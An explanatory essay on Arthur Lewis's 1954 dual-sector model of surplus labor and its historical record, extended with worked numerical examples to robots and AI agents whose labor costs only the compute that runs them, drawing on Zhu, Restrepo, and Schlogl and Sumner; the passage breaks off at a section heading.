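# Arthur Lewis's dual-sector model and AI as an unlimited supply of labor

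## Lewis's 1954 model: how growth can leave wages flat

The dual-sector model, a theory of how poor economies grow, was published in 1954 by the St. Lucian economist Arthur Lewis and helped to win him a Nobel Prize in 1979. It grew partly out of a puzzle about British history. In an autobiographical essay reprinted in *The Nobel Laureate Celebrations*, Lewis recalled that real wages in Britain had apparently stayed more or less level for the first fifty years of the Industrial Revolution, while profits and savings soared. Standard theory predicted that more investment would raise wages and lower the return on capital. On a walk in Bangkok in August 1952, Lewis realized that he could solve the puzzle by dropping the assumption that the quantity of labor is fixed. If employers can always find more workers at the going wage, an economy can grow for decades without paying them more. The question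 of whether growth will raise wages has returned because AI agents look like workers whom an employer can copy at will. A 2020 book, *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation*, links automation to Lewis by name and describes it as creating "unlimited supplies of artificial labor". Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, takes up the same idea without citing Lewis, and argues that agents are only as plentiful as the computing capacity that runs them. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) concludes that once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages will converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce what people do.

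### Two sectors and a reservoir of workers

In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954), Lewis divided the economy into two sectors according to their use of capital. The capitalist sector uses reproducible capital, such as machines and buildings, and pays the owners for it. The subsistence sector is everything else. This division is not quite the same as the one between industry and farming, although Wang and Piesse (2010) note in *The Micro-foundations of Dual Economy Models* that much of the later literature treats the two as interchangeable. A sugar plantation belongs to the capitalist sector, for example, while a city porter looking for bags to carry belongs to the subsistence sector. A state-owned factory also counts as capitalist. Lewis meant the model for places like Egypt, India and Jamaica, and said it did not fit Britain or the parts of Africa and Latin America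 where male labor was scarce.

Lewis's extra workers came first from family farms so small that if some members left, the rest could bring in the same harvest by working harder. He added dockworkers waiting for casual jobs, market traders who each made only a few sales, and servants and office messengers whom employers kept on because custom discouraged turning people away. In Barbados, 16 percent of the population was in domestic service. Women working at home were another reserve, and Lewis thought that in some countries only a lack of jobs kept them there. Women's employment varied widely even within Britain, where in 1939 Lancashire had 52 women in paid work for every 100 men and South Wales had 15. Population growth kept adding workers, since development cuts death rates quickly, from around 40 per thousand to around 12, and affects birth rates later and less surely. Lewis rejected one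 source, Marx's workers displaced by machines, because he thought the opposite had happened historically.

Much of the early argument about the model concerned the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more worker with everything else held fixed. Lewis wrote that in overcrowded sectors this could be negligible, zero or even negative. Taken literally, that claim is hard to defend, because surveys in poor countries almost always find positive, if low, returns to labor, as Gollin (2014) reports in *The Lewis Model*. A weaker version has some support. Gollin cites a calculation by Foster and Rosenzweig that India could release about a fifth of its farm workers without losing output if farms grew to an efficient size.

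But Lewis had said in the original paper that the point was not fundamental, and he said so again, rather testily, in 1968. The model needs surplus labor, meaning that more workers will move to new jobs at the going wage than employers want to hire. A trader who adds a little to the nation's output will take a factory job just as readily as one who adds nothing, if the factory pays better. Wang and Piesse call surplus labor "absolute" when a worker's marginal product is zero or negative, and "relative" when it is positive but less than what the worker receives. As long as workers of either type outnumber the jobs on offer at the going wage, supply is unlimited in Lewis's sense, and employers can hire more workers without raising wages.

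### What sets the wage

An employer has to offer at least what people can get by staying where they are. On a family farm, that is a share of the harvest. Suppose five people grow 100 sacks of grain and divide them equally. The fifth person's work may add only 2 sacks, but nobody will give up 20 sacks for a job that pays 10. The floor under wages is therefore the farm's average product, which can be far above the marginal product. Where farmers pay rent, Lewis expected landlords to take everything above a conventional standard of living, so that standard becomes the floor. He did not think it mattered much which floor applied.

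In practice the capitalist wage is higher than subsistence earnings, and Lewis put the usual gap at "30 per cent. or more". Part of the gap only covers the higher cost of living in towns. The rest might compensate workers for the regimentation of factory life, reflect the greater usefulness of experienced workers, or have become a matter of status that workers expect employers to respect. The argument still holds, because subsistence earnings still determine a wage that is a third above them.

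Lewis pointed out that if wages depend on what peasants earn, plantation owners gain by keeping peasants unproductive. He accused every imperial power in modern Africa of impoverishing the subsistence economy by taking land, forcing labor, or imposing taxes that drove people to work for capitalist employers.

Capitalist firms behave conventionally, hiring until one more worker would add no more than the wage. Everyone else remains in the subsistence sector. Gollin finds it odd that capital never goes to those people, since a small amount of equipment ought to be very productive in the hands of someone who has none. Lewis said only that scarce capital should not be spread thinly over all the labor. Gollin reads this as an unstated assumption that capital can't be divided into small amounts, or that capital markets fail. The division into two sectors depends on that assumption.

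### Why profits become more capital

While wages stay flat, the gains from growth go to profits. Lewis thought the central problem of development was to explain how a country that saves 4 or 5 percent of its national income turns into one that saves 12 to 15 percent. He estimated that wage and salary earners together hardly ever save as much as 3 percent of national income, and landlords in poor countries spend most of their rents. The people who save and invest productively are those who receive profits, so he thought a country's saving rises because profits take a larger share of its income, not because people become thriftier. On this account, poor countries save little because their capitalist sector is small.

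Reinvested profits buy more capital, which makes it worthwhile to hire more workers, who generate more profit. Thomas Malthus had doubted that this could continue, since the return on capital should fall as capital accumulates. Lewis sided with David Ricardo, who replied that with unlimited labor, employers can always find workers to use the new capital. Capital per worker need not rise, so the return need not fall. Better technology inside the capitalist sector raises the return, because employers do not have to share any of the benefit with workers. Bank credit can also speed up this process. Banks create money, employers use it to hire idle people to build roads or irrigation channels, and prices rise until the new capital starts producing.

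This part of the model has aged worst. According to Gollin, current evidence on saving is inconsistent with the idea that only capitalists invest productively. He also thinks Lewis overlooked the importance of productivity growth. Rugitsky (2026), in *Against the Lewis Model*, objects on political grounds that the theory helped legitimize a continuous concentration of income by making growth depend on it.

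Lewis named capital and natural resources as the real bottlenecks to growth when labor is unlimited. If land or minerals run short, employers may still get all the workers they want at a constant wage, but rising rents will reduce their profits. This was a major worry for Ricardo and a smaller one for Lewis, because farming technology had improved so much. A country might also lack welders, engineers or administrators at any given moment, but Lewis called skilled labor only a "quasi-bottleneck", since capitalists or their government would train more people once the capital was there to employ them.

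### An example with 100 workers

A numerical example, not Lewis's own, shows the mechanism. The capitalist sector's output is √(K×L), where K is its capital and L is the number of workers it employs. The country has 100 workers. Each worker outside the sector produces and earns 0.75, while each worker inside it earns 1, a third more.

With this formula, the marginal product of labor is ½√(K/L). Employers hire until it falls to the wage of 1, which happens when L equals K/4. Doubling capital therefore doubles employment, until there is nobody left to hire.

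| Capital | Workers in the capitalist sector | Wage | Capitalist output | Profits | National income | Profits as a share of national income | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 1 | 50 | 25 | 106.25 | 23.5% | 25% |
| 200 | 50 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 137.5 | 36.4% | 25% |
| 400 | 100 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 25% |
| 800 | 100 | 1.41 | 282.8 | 141.4 | 282.8 | 50% | 17.7% |

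Between the first row and the third, national income nearly doubles and profits quadruple, but the wage stays the same. Workers' average earnings still rise from 0.81 to 1, because 75 of them go from earning 0.75 to earning 1.

The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labor share is the fraction that goes to workers. Here the capital share rises from 23.5 to 50 percent, and the labor share (counting everyone in the subsistence sector as a worker) falls from 76.5 to 50 percent. The capital share rises only because the capitalist sector grows from under half of the economy to all of it. Employers aren't squeezing their workers harder, since under the square-root formula profits are half of that sector's output in every row.

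The example doesn't depend on idle workers either. The capitalist wage stays flat even though each worker who leaves the subsistence sector reduces its output by 0.75, which means the marginal product there is well above zero.

The model produces the rise in saving that Lewis wanted to explain. If capitalists save a fifth of their profits and nobody else saves, the national saving rate starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 10 percent by the third row. Capital grows by 5 percent a year, so the wage stays at 1 for about 28 years. Technical progress does not help employees during that time. If the capitalist sector becomes 10 percent more productive when capital is 100, it hires about five more people and the return on capital rises from 25 percent to just over 30 percent, but the wage stays at 1.

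In the last row, no one is left to hire. More capital per worker now raises the marginal product of labor, employers must compete for workers, and the wage rises to 1.41. The return on capital, which had held at 25 percent until then, falls to 17.7 percent.

### How the flat-wage phase ends

The moment when surplus labor runs out, and further investment begins to raise wages, is now called the Lewis turning point. In the example, it comes when capital reaches 400. Lewis expected it to arrive even in a country with a growing population, as long as capital grew faster. If employing 1 percent more people takes an investment of 3 percent of national income, a country investing 12 percent can absorb population growth of 4 percent a year, a higher rate than almost any country had at the time. He regarded the question of what determines wages after the turning point as unsolved and did not try to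 answer it. The 1.41 in the table relies on the standard assumption that competition makes the wage equal to the marginal product.

The expansion can also stop while surplus labor remains. Lewis mentioned plagues, earthquakes and revolutions as possible causes, and gave four economic reasons why wages might rise enough to halt investment.

One is that fewer people are left to share the harvest. If the subsistence sector in the example instead produced a fixed 56.25 however many people worked in it, the marginal product of labor there would be zero. With 75 people, each would get 0.75, as before. With 50, each would get 1.125, and no one would leave for a wage of 1. Wang and Piesse make the same point more generally, that earnings in the subsistence sector rise whenever surplus workers leave, unless population growth replaces them. So zero marginal product, which critics attacked as the model's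 weak foundation, makes a flat wage harder to sustain.

Rising food prices can also push wages up. If peasants grow the food and the capitalist sector makes everything else, hiring more factory workers increases demand for food, and employers must pay higher wages just to maintain their workers' living standards. Lewis thought this the most interesting of his four reasons, and concluded from it that industry cannot grow for long if farming stagnates. His third reason is that more productive peasants earn more, and so cost more to hire, unless food prices fall faster than harvests grow. Japan avoided this between 1880 and 1910, when farm productivity doubled but higher rents and taxes diverted much of the increase into capital formation, which also held wages down. Finally, workers in the capitalist sector may come to expect a higher standard of living and secure it through trade unions or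 their employers' consciences.

### When other countries still have surplus labor

All of this assumes a closed economy. In an open one, Lewis saw that capitalists who had used up their own country's surplus labor could still draw on that of neighboring countries, either by bringing in workers or by investing abroad.

Lewis thought that small-scale immigration, such as 100,000 Puerto Ricans a year, had a negligible effect on wages in the United States. But he thought free migration from India and China would lower American wages until they exceeded Asian ones only by the cost of moving plus the usual gap. He believed this was one reason unions in high-wage countries fought immigration so hard.

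Trade unions were slower to control the export of capital than immigration, so investing abroad was the easier way for capitalists to avoid rising wages. A factory built abroad employs nobody at home once it is running. If two countries had identical resources, wages in the investing country could not rise until investment had exhausted the other's surplus labor. Lewis did not call this inevitable, because capital also follows natural resources, familiar institutions and other capital, and often goes to countries that are already rich. Workers at home may also recover some of the loss if the investment makes their imports cheaper. Rugitsky complains that later economists almost entirely ignored this half of the paper and looked for turning points one country at a time.

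Lewis also used the open-economy version of his model to explain the other puzzle that had come to him in Bangkok, why coffee is so cheap relative to steel. Suppose a day's work in a rich country yields 3 units of food or 3 of steel, and a day's work in a poor one yields 1 of food or 1 of rubber. Rubber workers earn 1 unit of food a day, because that is what they could grow for themselves. If rubber output per day triples, they still earn 1 unit of food, and steelworkers get three times as much rubber for their steel. Wages in the poor country would rise only if its own food production improved. Lewis's real example was sugar, where output per acre had roughly trebled in 75 years, a record unmatched by any other major industry, while sugar workers still went barefoot and lived in shacks.

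## Does investment use up surplus labor? The historical record and the case of robots

Lewis expected investment to use up surplus labor eventually. Karl Marx had argued in *Capital* (1867) that it never would, because employers keep recreating the surplus. In a boom they hire the unemployed and wages rise. Higher wages give employers a reason to buy machines, the machines replace workers, and those workers rejoin what Marx called the reserve army, the unemployed and underemployed people whose presence holds wages down. This can happen without population growth. Rugitsky points out that the reserve army doesn't have to keep growing either, as long as it keeps re-forming.

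Lewis rejected the argument in a few lines "on empirical grounds", because investment had in the past shrunk the reserve army, and added that economists had "lost interest in arguments about what is 'theoretically' possible". Applying his model to AI means reopening the question, since AI is a machine that can replace workers. A long spell of flat wages should eventually end if Lewis read the record correctly, but if Marx did, it can return whenever wages start to rise.

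### Britain, 1770 to 1900

Lewis later called Britain between 1780 and 1870 the chief historical example behind his model, and at first sight it fits well. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reports that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late 18th century to over 40 percent in the mid-19th, and the return on capital roughly doubled.

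But Allen doubts that surplus labor had much to do with it. Only 36 percent of British workers were in farming in 1801, against 75 to 80 percent in the countries Lewis was writing about. The poor law paid men to stay in the countryside, and British wages, though stagnant, were already among the highest in Europe and Asia. Allen gets the same two phases from a model without surplus labor. New technology raises the demand for capital, savings come out of profits and rents, as in Lewis's model, and wages lag until investment has caught up with the technology.

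Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks there was less of a pause. Using newer estimates of British output, he finds that output per worker rose by about 16 percent between 1770 and 1820 and real earnings by about 12 percent. A wider gap between the two opened after 1820 and had mostly closed by 1850. On these figures, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. The population was also growing at 1.13 percent a year, and Crafts estimates that in earlier times this would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

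In Crafts's figures, profits still rose from 17.2 percent of income in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860, but the gain came out of landowners' share, and labor's share hardly changed. Much of the disagreement with Allen is about prices. Living standards depend on the price of what workers buy, whereas labor's share depends on the price of what they produce, and British exports such as cotton cloth were getting much cheaper. Crafts correctly uses the price of output to calculate labor's share. He says economists who want a precedent for labor-saving technology seriously reducing labor's share should "look elsewhere".

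Britain's history supports Lewis's model less than he believed. Wages did start rising quickly after 1840, which counts against the view that the reserve army of labor always holds them down, but they probably didn't rise because the pool of farm workers had run out.

### India and China

Theodore Schultz, who shared the 1979 Nobel Prize with Lewis, used India's influenza epidemic of 1918–19 to test for surplus labor. According to Olken's *Labor Lecture 1* (2021), the epidemic killed 6 percent of the population and reduced the workforce by about 8 percent. If about 25 percent of farm workers had contributed nothing, farm output should not have fallen. But Schultz found that farmers sowed less land after the epidemic, and he concluded that Indian farming had no surplus labor.

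The influenza test is weaker evidence against Lewis than it looks. Influenza struck some households hard and spared others, while Lewis had in mind people leaving families that could manage without them. The test also measures whether the marginal product of labor is zero, which Lewis's model does not require. In the 1968 passage that Gollin quotes, Lewis accepted that an hour's work on a farm always produces something, but he still thought India or Egypt could move perhaps 10 percent of its unskilled workers out of the non-capitalist sector without losing much output.

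China offers a more direct test, because wages there rose after a long period of rapid investment. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2010), in *China Has Reached the Lewis Turning Point*, used wage surveys because the employment statistics were poor. They found real wages rising clearly from 2003, even in the slack seasons, when farms need the fewest people and surplus workers should be easiest to find. Kroeber (2010) also thought China was entering its turning point, judging by the age structure of its workforce, and called counting surplus farm workers with the available data "a fruitless task". Others disagreed, pointing to the roughly 350 million people still in farming. In March 2010 a counsellor to China's State Council argued that the country had enough labor for another 40 years.

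Rising wages alone can't settle this, because Lewis said they also rise when peasants become more productive. Gollin adds that another of the model's predictions failed. Capital's share of income should climb before the turning point, as it does in the example with 100 workers, but estimates by the economist Alwyn Young show it roughly flat in China from 1978 to 1997 and in four other East Asian economies from 1960 to 1990. Gollin thinks ordinary growth with an expanding workforce describes these economies better. Even so, China invested heavily for decades and its poorest workers became more expensive to hire, which is closer to Lewis's prediction than to Marx's.

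### Where the surplus came from

Lewis assumed that surplus labor already existed, but in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, it had to be created. Giovanni Arrighi showed in 1970 that labor was scarce there from 1903 to 1920. According to Rugitsky's account of that study, Lewis's model fitted Rhodesia only briefly in the 1920s, after a long effort to take land from Africans and make them dependent on wages. Rugitsky tells a similar story about Brazil, where, from the 1960s, mechanized farms pushed peasants onto smaller and poorer plots.

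Lewis could reply that he excluded the parts of Africa where male labor was scarce, and that he himself accused colonial governments of deliberately impoverishing peasants. But in his paper, impoverishing peasants only lowers the wage of surplus labor that already exists, whereas in Arrighi's account it creates the surplus.

Sender and Cramer (2025), in *What Development Economists Miss in the Lewis Model*, consider the model "less wrong" than many others but think coercion should be at its center. Lewis assumed that women would take paid work once there were jobs for them. In Sender and Cramer's interviews in rural Ethiopia and Uganda, women often said they went out to work because a father or husband had died, fallen ill or left. The two also cite research on men who used force to stop women from taking jobs. The manager of an Ethiopian coffee plantation told them in 2013 what it cost to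 lease prisoners from the state.

They also criticize economists who read "capitalist sector" as "factories" and so overlook capital-intensive farms. Peru exported no blueberries in 2010 and was the world's largest exporter by the early 2020s, thanks to expensive plant breeding, computer-managed irrigation and refrigerated transport.

### Does surplus labor keep coming back?

Gollin concludes that the model's assumptions and predictions conflict "almost uniformly" with the evidence, but that its basic picture of a divided economy is right. Workers in rich countries produce about four times as much as workers in poor ones outside farming, and about 45 times as much in farming. So in poor countries, some businesses are not far behind the rich world, but the people around them are very far behind it. The data do not show a single subsistence wage, however. Living standards have risen in most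 poor countries, and in 2009 spending in rural China was about as unequal as in Nicaragua as a whole.

Rugitsky goes much further. He thinks Lewis had the history backwards, and that capitalism starts with scarce labor and makes it abundant. His main evidence from rich countries is that the average wage of American private-sector production workers almost doubled between 1948 and 1979, then rose by only 11 percent over the next four decades. In his view, strong unions and the political aftermath of the 1930s kept labor scarce for about 25 years after the Second World War, and Lewis, writing in 1954, mistook this exceptional period for the normal pattern. Rugitsky also cites research finding that wage pressure speeds up the adoption of labor-replacing technology, the mechanism Marx described. In Latin America, industry adopted capital-intensive methods early and left millions of dispossessed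 people in informal work.

I would not expect a defender of Lewis to concede the American case.

 

Flat wages do not prove that employers can hire without limit, because weak unions can also hold pay down. The open-economy half of Lewis's paper also predicts slow wage growth in a rich country whose companies can invest where labor is still in surplus, as American companies could in China during most of those years. Latin America is harder to explain. Lewis said in 1979 that its labor surplus had lasted because any population growing at 3 percent a year would have one. This is hard to reconcile with his 1954 calculation that a country investing 12 percent of its income could absorb growth of 4 percent.

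The historical cases don't rule out Marx's mechanism. Lewis rejected it because of what machines had done up to 1954, but machines that can do a much wider range of work could have a different effect.

### Robots as the reserve army

In *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army*, Schlogl and Sumner (2018) adapted Lewis's model to that possibility. They divide the economy by how easily machines can do the work. The automation-prone sector contains routine tasks such as lifting and drilling, and the automation-resistant sector tasks such as face-to-face creative work. A single farm or factory can include both.

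Robots then act like extra workers in the automation-prone sector, providing "unlimited supplies of artificial labor". Once a machine can do a job for less than people will accept, the workers who did it become surplus and look for work in the automation-resistant sector, mostly in services. Their competition for jobs holds down wages there too. Schlogl and Sumner expect stagnant pay rather than mass unemployment, at least in the short to medium term, with a growing share of income going to the owners of capital. In Lewis's model, a richer sector attracts workers from a poorer one, whereas here machines push workers out of a sector that is becoming more productive, often into a less productive one.

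In a simple invented example, an economy has 100 workers, each earning 1. The marginal product of labor in the resistant sector is 5/√L, where L is the number of people working there, so at a wage of 1 it employs 25. The other 75 do work that robots could do. Suppose robots become available in any quantity, and replacing one worker costs 0.8. Employers will then pay a person no more than 0.8 for that work, so people move to the resistant sector until the wage there also falls to 0.8. That sector then employs 39 people, and the other 61 keep their old jobs at the lower wage. If the cost of replacing a worker falls to 0.5, all 100 people end up in the resistant sector, still employed but earning 0.5 each.

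Real employers may not lay off workers so fast. Electronic payment put about 20,000 jobs at risk at Indonesia's toll gates, each of which had needed five employees working in shifts. The state-owned operator said it would move people to other posts, and by early 2018 Schlogl and Sumner had found no reports of mass layoffs. They could not tell whether the company was expanding, feared a political backlash or had not yet got round to layoffs.

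### Whether robots rule out a turning point

Schlogl and Sumner argue that this version of the model has no turning point, because the supply of artificial labor does not depend on population growth and is therefore "genuinely unlimited". The example suggests otherwise. If the cost of a robot falls again, from 0.5 to 0.25, the wage stays at 0.5, because the robots have nobody left to displace. People are scarce again, and anything that increases demand for their work will raise their pay, much as it would after a Lewis turning point. Schlogl and Sumner answer that technology keeps advancing and turns automation-resistant work into automation-prone work. But in that case, plentiful robots are not enough to postpone the turning point, and technology must also keep advancing.

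Building robots takes capital and natural resources, Lewis's two bottlenecks, whereas his surplus workers already existed and employers had only to pay them. In a poor country, robots therefore use scarce inputs to replace plentiful labor. Their supply is unlimited in Lewis's sense only while manufacturers can make more of them without each one costing more, and the same applies to AI systems and the chips and electricity they need. Schlogl and Sumner accept part of this point, noting that jobs in poor countries are technically easier to automate but that low wages make automating them less worthwhile.

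Schlogl and Sumner's figures for the amount of work at risk are out of date, since they all predate today's language models and agents. The main one, from the World Bank in 2016, was 1.8 billion jobs, or two-thirds of the developing world's workforce. They also cite a 2013 estimate that 47 percent of American employment was at risk, a 2016 estimate of 9 percent of jobs across rich countries, and a 2017 forecast of a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Schlogl and Sumner expected routine manual work to be automated first, which is why they thought the poorest countries had the most automatable jobs.

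### Cheaper AI and informal work in Latin America

Generative AI, by contrast, seems to expose educated workers with formal jobs more than informal workers, who lack legal protections and often work for themselves. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) reviews studies that found this pattern in Latin America. One of these studies, from 2024, found that generative AI could affect 26 to 38 percent of the region's jobs but put only 2 to 5 percent at serious risk of automation.

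They then model what happens when imported AI gets cheaper. Formal firms use machinery, workers and AI, while the informal sector uses only labor and gets less output from each additional worker. People can move freely between the two, and half start out in informal work. The two sectors resemble Lewis's but come from research on informal employment.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. When it is 0.8, AI and workers mostly complement each other, and a 1 percent fall in the price of AI increases formal employment. When it is 1.5, formal firms replace some workers with AI, and those workers move into informal employment. This is the reverse of Lewis's model, in which investment draws people out of such work.

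Formal employment falls only if substitution is fairly easy, with an elasticity above about 1.35, because cheaper AI also leads formal firms to expand and invest. If consumers switch readily between formal and informal products, the threshold rises to about 1.88. Nobody has directly estimated the elasticity for Latin America, and Montes-Rojas and colleagues consider anything from 0.8 to 1.6 plausible.

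Real wages rise in both cases, though nearly four times as much when AI complements workers. Even when formal firms shed workers, total income grows and people spend some of it on informal services, whose price rises. This is the demand that Schlogl and Sumner feared would be too weak to prevent stagnant wages. However, the model assumes that formal and informal workers earn the same wage, which makes a rise in real wages easier to obtain. The effects are also tiny, since the price of AI falls by only 1 percent and AI starts with a small role in production. The solution method is an approximation that works for small changes, so the result is of little use for predicting wages if AI becomes ten times cheaper and can do most of what formal workers do.

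## What happens to wages when AI labor costs only its compute

An AI agent that can do most office work resembles Lewis's surplus labor more closely than an electronic toll gate does, because an employer can move it from task to task and start more copies at the same price. That price is the cost of compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power that run AI systems. Schlogl and Sumner cited Lewis, but in writing about robots. Zhu and, separately, Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, work out what happens to wages when employers can rent AI labor for the price of its compute, though neither cites Lewis.

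### A ceiling without a floor

Most of Lewis's model carries over to AI labor. AI systems take the place of surplus workers, and compute cost takes the place of the subsistence wage. Other uses of compute play the role of the family farm, since an employer has to pay at least what other customers would pay for the same compute.

Lewis's wage was both a floor and a ceiling on factory pay, since nobody would leave the farm for less and employers could easily replace a worker who asked for more. AI provides only a ceiling. For work that AI can do, an employer will pay a person no more than the cost of the compute that would do it, which may not be enough to live on. This ceiling also falls whenever AI needs less compute to do the same work.

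AI labor also changes who gets paid. In Lewis's model, a farmhand who took a factory job earned about a third more, so poor people could move into better jobs even while factory wages stayed flat. That benefit disappears when an employer rents another AI agent, because the payment goes to whoever owns the compute.

Workers gain if AI, the alternative to hiring them, is expensive, whereas Lewis's plantation owners gained when peasants stayed unproductive. Zhu points out that a tax on compute would raise the ceiling on wages, while cheaper electricity for data centers or more competition among chipmakers would lower it.

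### The 100 workers again

In the earlier example with 100 workers, output is √(K×L) and surplus labor runs out when capital reaches 400. When capital reaches 800, the wage has risen to 1.41. If employers can also rent any number of AI agents for 1 each, and each agent does exactly what a worker does, the wage stays at 1. With capital of 800, employers want 200 workers or agents at that price, so they hire all 100 people and rent 100 agents.

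| AI available | Capital | Agents in use | Wage | Output | Share paid to people | Share paid to owners of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 0 | 1.41 | 282.8 | 50% | 0% |
| Any number at 1 each | 800 | 100 | 1 | 400 | 25% | 25% |
| Any number at 1 each | 1,600 | 300 | 1 | 800 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Any number at 0.5 each | 800 | 700 | 0.50 | 800 | 6.25% | 43.75% |
| Only 50 agents | 800 | 50 | 1.15 | 346.4 | 33.3% | 16.7% |

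Owners of other capital receive the remaining half of output in every row. While agents cost 1, the return on that capital stays at 25 percent no matter how much capital there is, so investment can continue without reaching a Lewis turning point. People's share of output halves each time capital doubles.

If the cost of an agent halves, the wage halves too, to 0.5. But people in the subsistence sector used to earn 0.75. If that sector still exists, they will go back to it and leave the capitalist sector to the agents, which reverses the movement that Lewis called development. They will accept 0.5 only if they can no longer go back, for example because the land now has other uses. In a rich country, people might instead fall back on a job that AI cannot do, or on welfare benefits.

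A shortage of compute changes the result. With only 50 agents available, employers bid up both the wage and the rent of an agent to 1.15, and the owners of compute keep the extra 0.15. If capital then doubles to 1,600 and compute does not grow, the wage rises to 1.63. Whether investment raises wages therefore depends on whether the supply of compute can grow with it.

### Zhu's ceiling in dollars

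In Zhu's formula for the compute-cost ceiling, the wage cannot exceed λ × k × r. Here λ is the number of hours of agent work that match one hour of a person's, k is the compute intensity, or the number of units of compute an agent needs to do an hour's work, and r is the hourly rent of one unit, such as an Nvidia H100 AI chip. Firms use only agents if people cost more than this and only people if they cost less, so where both do the same work, the wage must equal λ × k × r.

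Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and an agent running on one works as well as a person. The ceiling on a person's wage is then $2 an hour. For simpler tasks, such as sorting documents, a small model might need only a twentieth of a chip, which lowers the ceiling to 10 cents an hour. If the chip rented for $5 an hour, a person twice as productive as the best agents could earn up to $10 an hour.

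Zhu took the $2 from 2024 prices, when on-demand rentals cost $2 to $5 an hour and multi-year contracts about $1.50. A newer rental price is easy to substitute, since doubling r doubles the ceiling, but updating the estimate also requires a newer value for k. If better algorithms halved k every year, the ceiling would fall from $2 to 25 cents in three years without any change in chip prices. Zhu's value for k is only a rough guess, between half an hour and two hours of chip time for an hour of a senior professional's work.

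Few people in rich countries would work for $2 an hour, so where the ceiling is that low, the formula implies that people will stop doing the task. Their pay then depends on the rest of their job. Zhu compares a junior paralegal, who spends about 80 percent of the time on work that agents can do, with a senior litigator, who spends about 30 percent. The paralegal's pay comes under pressure, while the litigator's may rise, because cheap document review makes strategy and courtroom work more valuable. The formula leaves out anything employers pay for besides output, such as having someone who is legally accountable.

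*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) describes a similar transition in stages. Firms use no AI until the AI sector's productivity reaches a threshold. Above it, they use more and more AI, and the wage of replaceable workers equals the price of the AI that could replace them. Past a second threshold, AI does all the replaceable work in the sector that makes final goods.

Average pay can change much less than pay for the tasks that have a ceiling of a few dollars. Even in the extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower in 2030 than they would have been without AI.

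### Is the supply of compute unlimited?

Zhu argues that an AI agent is a way of turning compute into labor. Copying the program may be free, but every running copy occupies a chip and uses electricity. The supply of agents is therefore only as elastic as the supply of compute, which depends on chip factories, power, water, land and politics. For this reason, Zhu disputes that the near-zero cost of copying software makes the supply of AI labor unlimited and must drive wages to zero.

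This is a good objection to a wage of zero, but it does not show how scarce compute will be. Zhu assumes, but does not model, that the supply of compute is fairly inelastic in the short run and moderately elastic later. In the 100-worker example, that puts the economy somewhere between the row with 50 agents and the rows that allow any number of agents.

*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, a blog post from January 2025, explains why economists' usual rules give conflicting predictions about the price of labor from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any work people can. When the human population grows, the additional people find productive work and labor stays valuable. If the same is true of AGI, the chips that run it will stay expensive. But when demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it and usually learn to make it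 more cheaply. If that applies to AGI, its price will fall. The outcome depends on whether new uses for AI labor appear faster than new chips. The post's guess, based on how much calculation a brain does, is that even superhuman AGI would probably cost well under 10 cents an hour to run at the prices of the time, and less later.

Chip rents alone can't show what will happen to wages. A rising rent might mean that compute is getting scarcer, which would protect wages, or that each chip can now do more work, in which case the cost of replacing a person can fall even as the rent rises. A better indicator is k × r, the cost of an hour of AI work of a given quality.

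Compute may have to grow a great deal before it is abundant, so "unlimited" seems a poor description of it in the early years of AGI. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10²¹ operations per second, citing a 2023 source, and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those figures, the world's computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. This is weak evidence about today's limit, because capacity has grown since then and an AI system may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

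### Restrepo's long run

Restrepo's model is mainly about what happens after those early years. It assumes that AI can do every kind of work if given enough compute, and that the amount of compute grows without limit. This includes physical work, since computers can control machines, and work like therapy or nursing, where Restrepo assumes extra compute can make up for any lack of a human touch. I expect many readers to object to that last assumption, but the model still allows people to keep doing such work if automating it costs too much.

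The model divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's possible examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or perhaps academic economics, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

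Eventually AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work. This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which people should specialize in whatever they are relatively good at. But suppose AI made all the bread and people made all the wine. As compute grew, the supply of bread would grow while the supply of wine stayed the same, until wine became expensive enough to be worth making with compute. AI would then make wine too, though people might also continue to make it.

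From then on, a worker earns the value of the compute needed to do the same work. If everything is bottleneck work, output is A × (Q + H), where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute needed to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Suppose A is 1, H is 100 and Q is 1,000. Output is 1,100, and people receive 100 of it, or about 9 percent. If compute grows to 10,000, people still receive 100, but that is only 1 percent of output. Total wages stop growing, and labor's share of income approaches zero as compute grows.

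Wages differ by skill. Someone who can do two tasks, one needing 2 units of compute and the other 10, will do the second and earn the price of 10 units. Supplementary work that remains human pays less than the compute needed to do it would cost, because otherwise AI would take it over. Such work can therefore provide steady jobs but not steadily rising pay. In *We Won't Be Missed*, a set of slides on the same model, Restrepo considers sport and art, where all the value comes from watching people perform. He thinks even an art form everyone considered infinitely valuable would sustain growing wages only for a select few.

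### Why average wages need not fall

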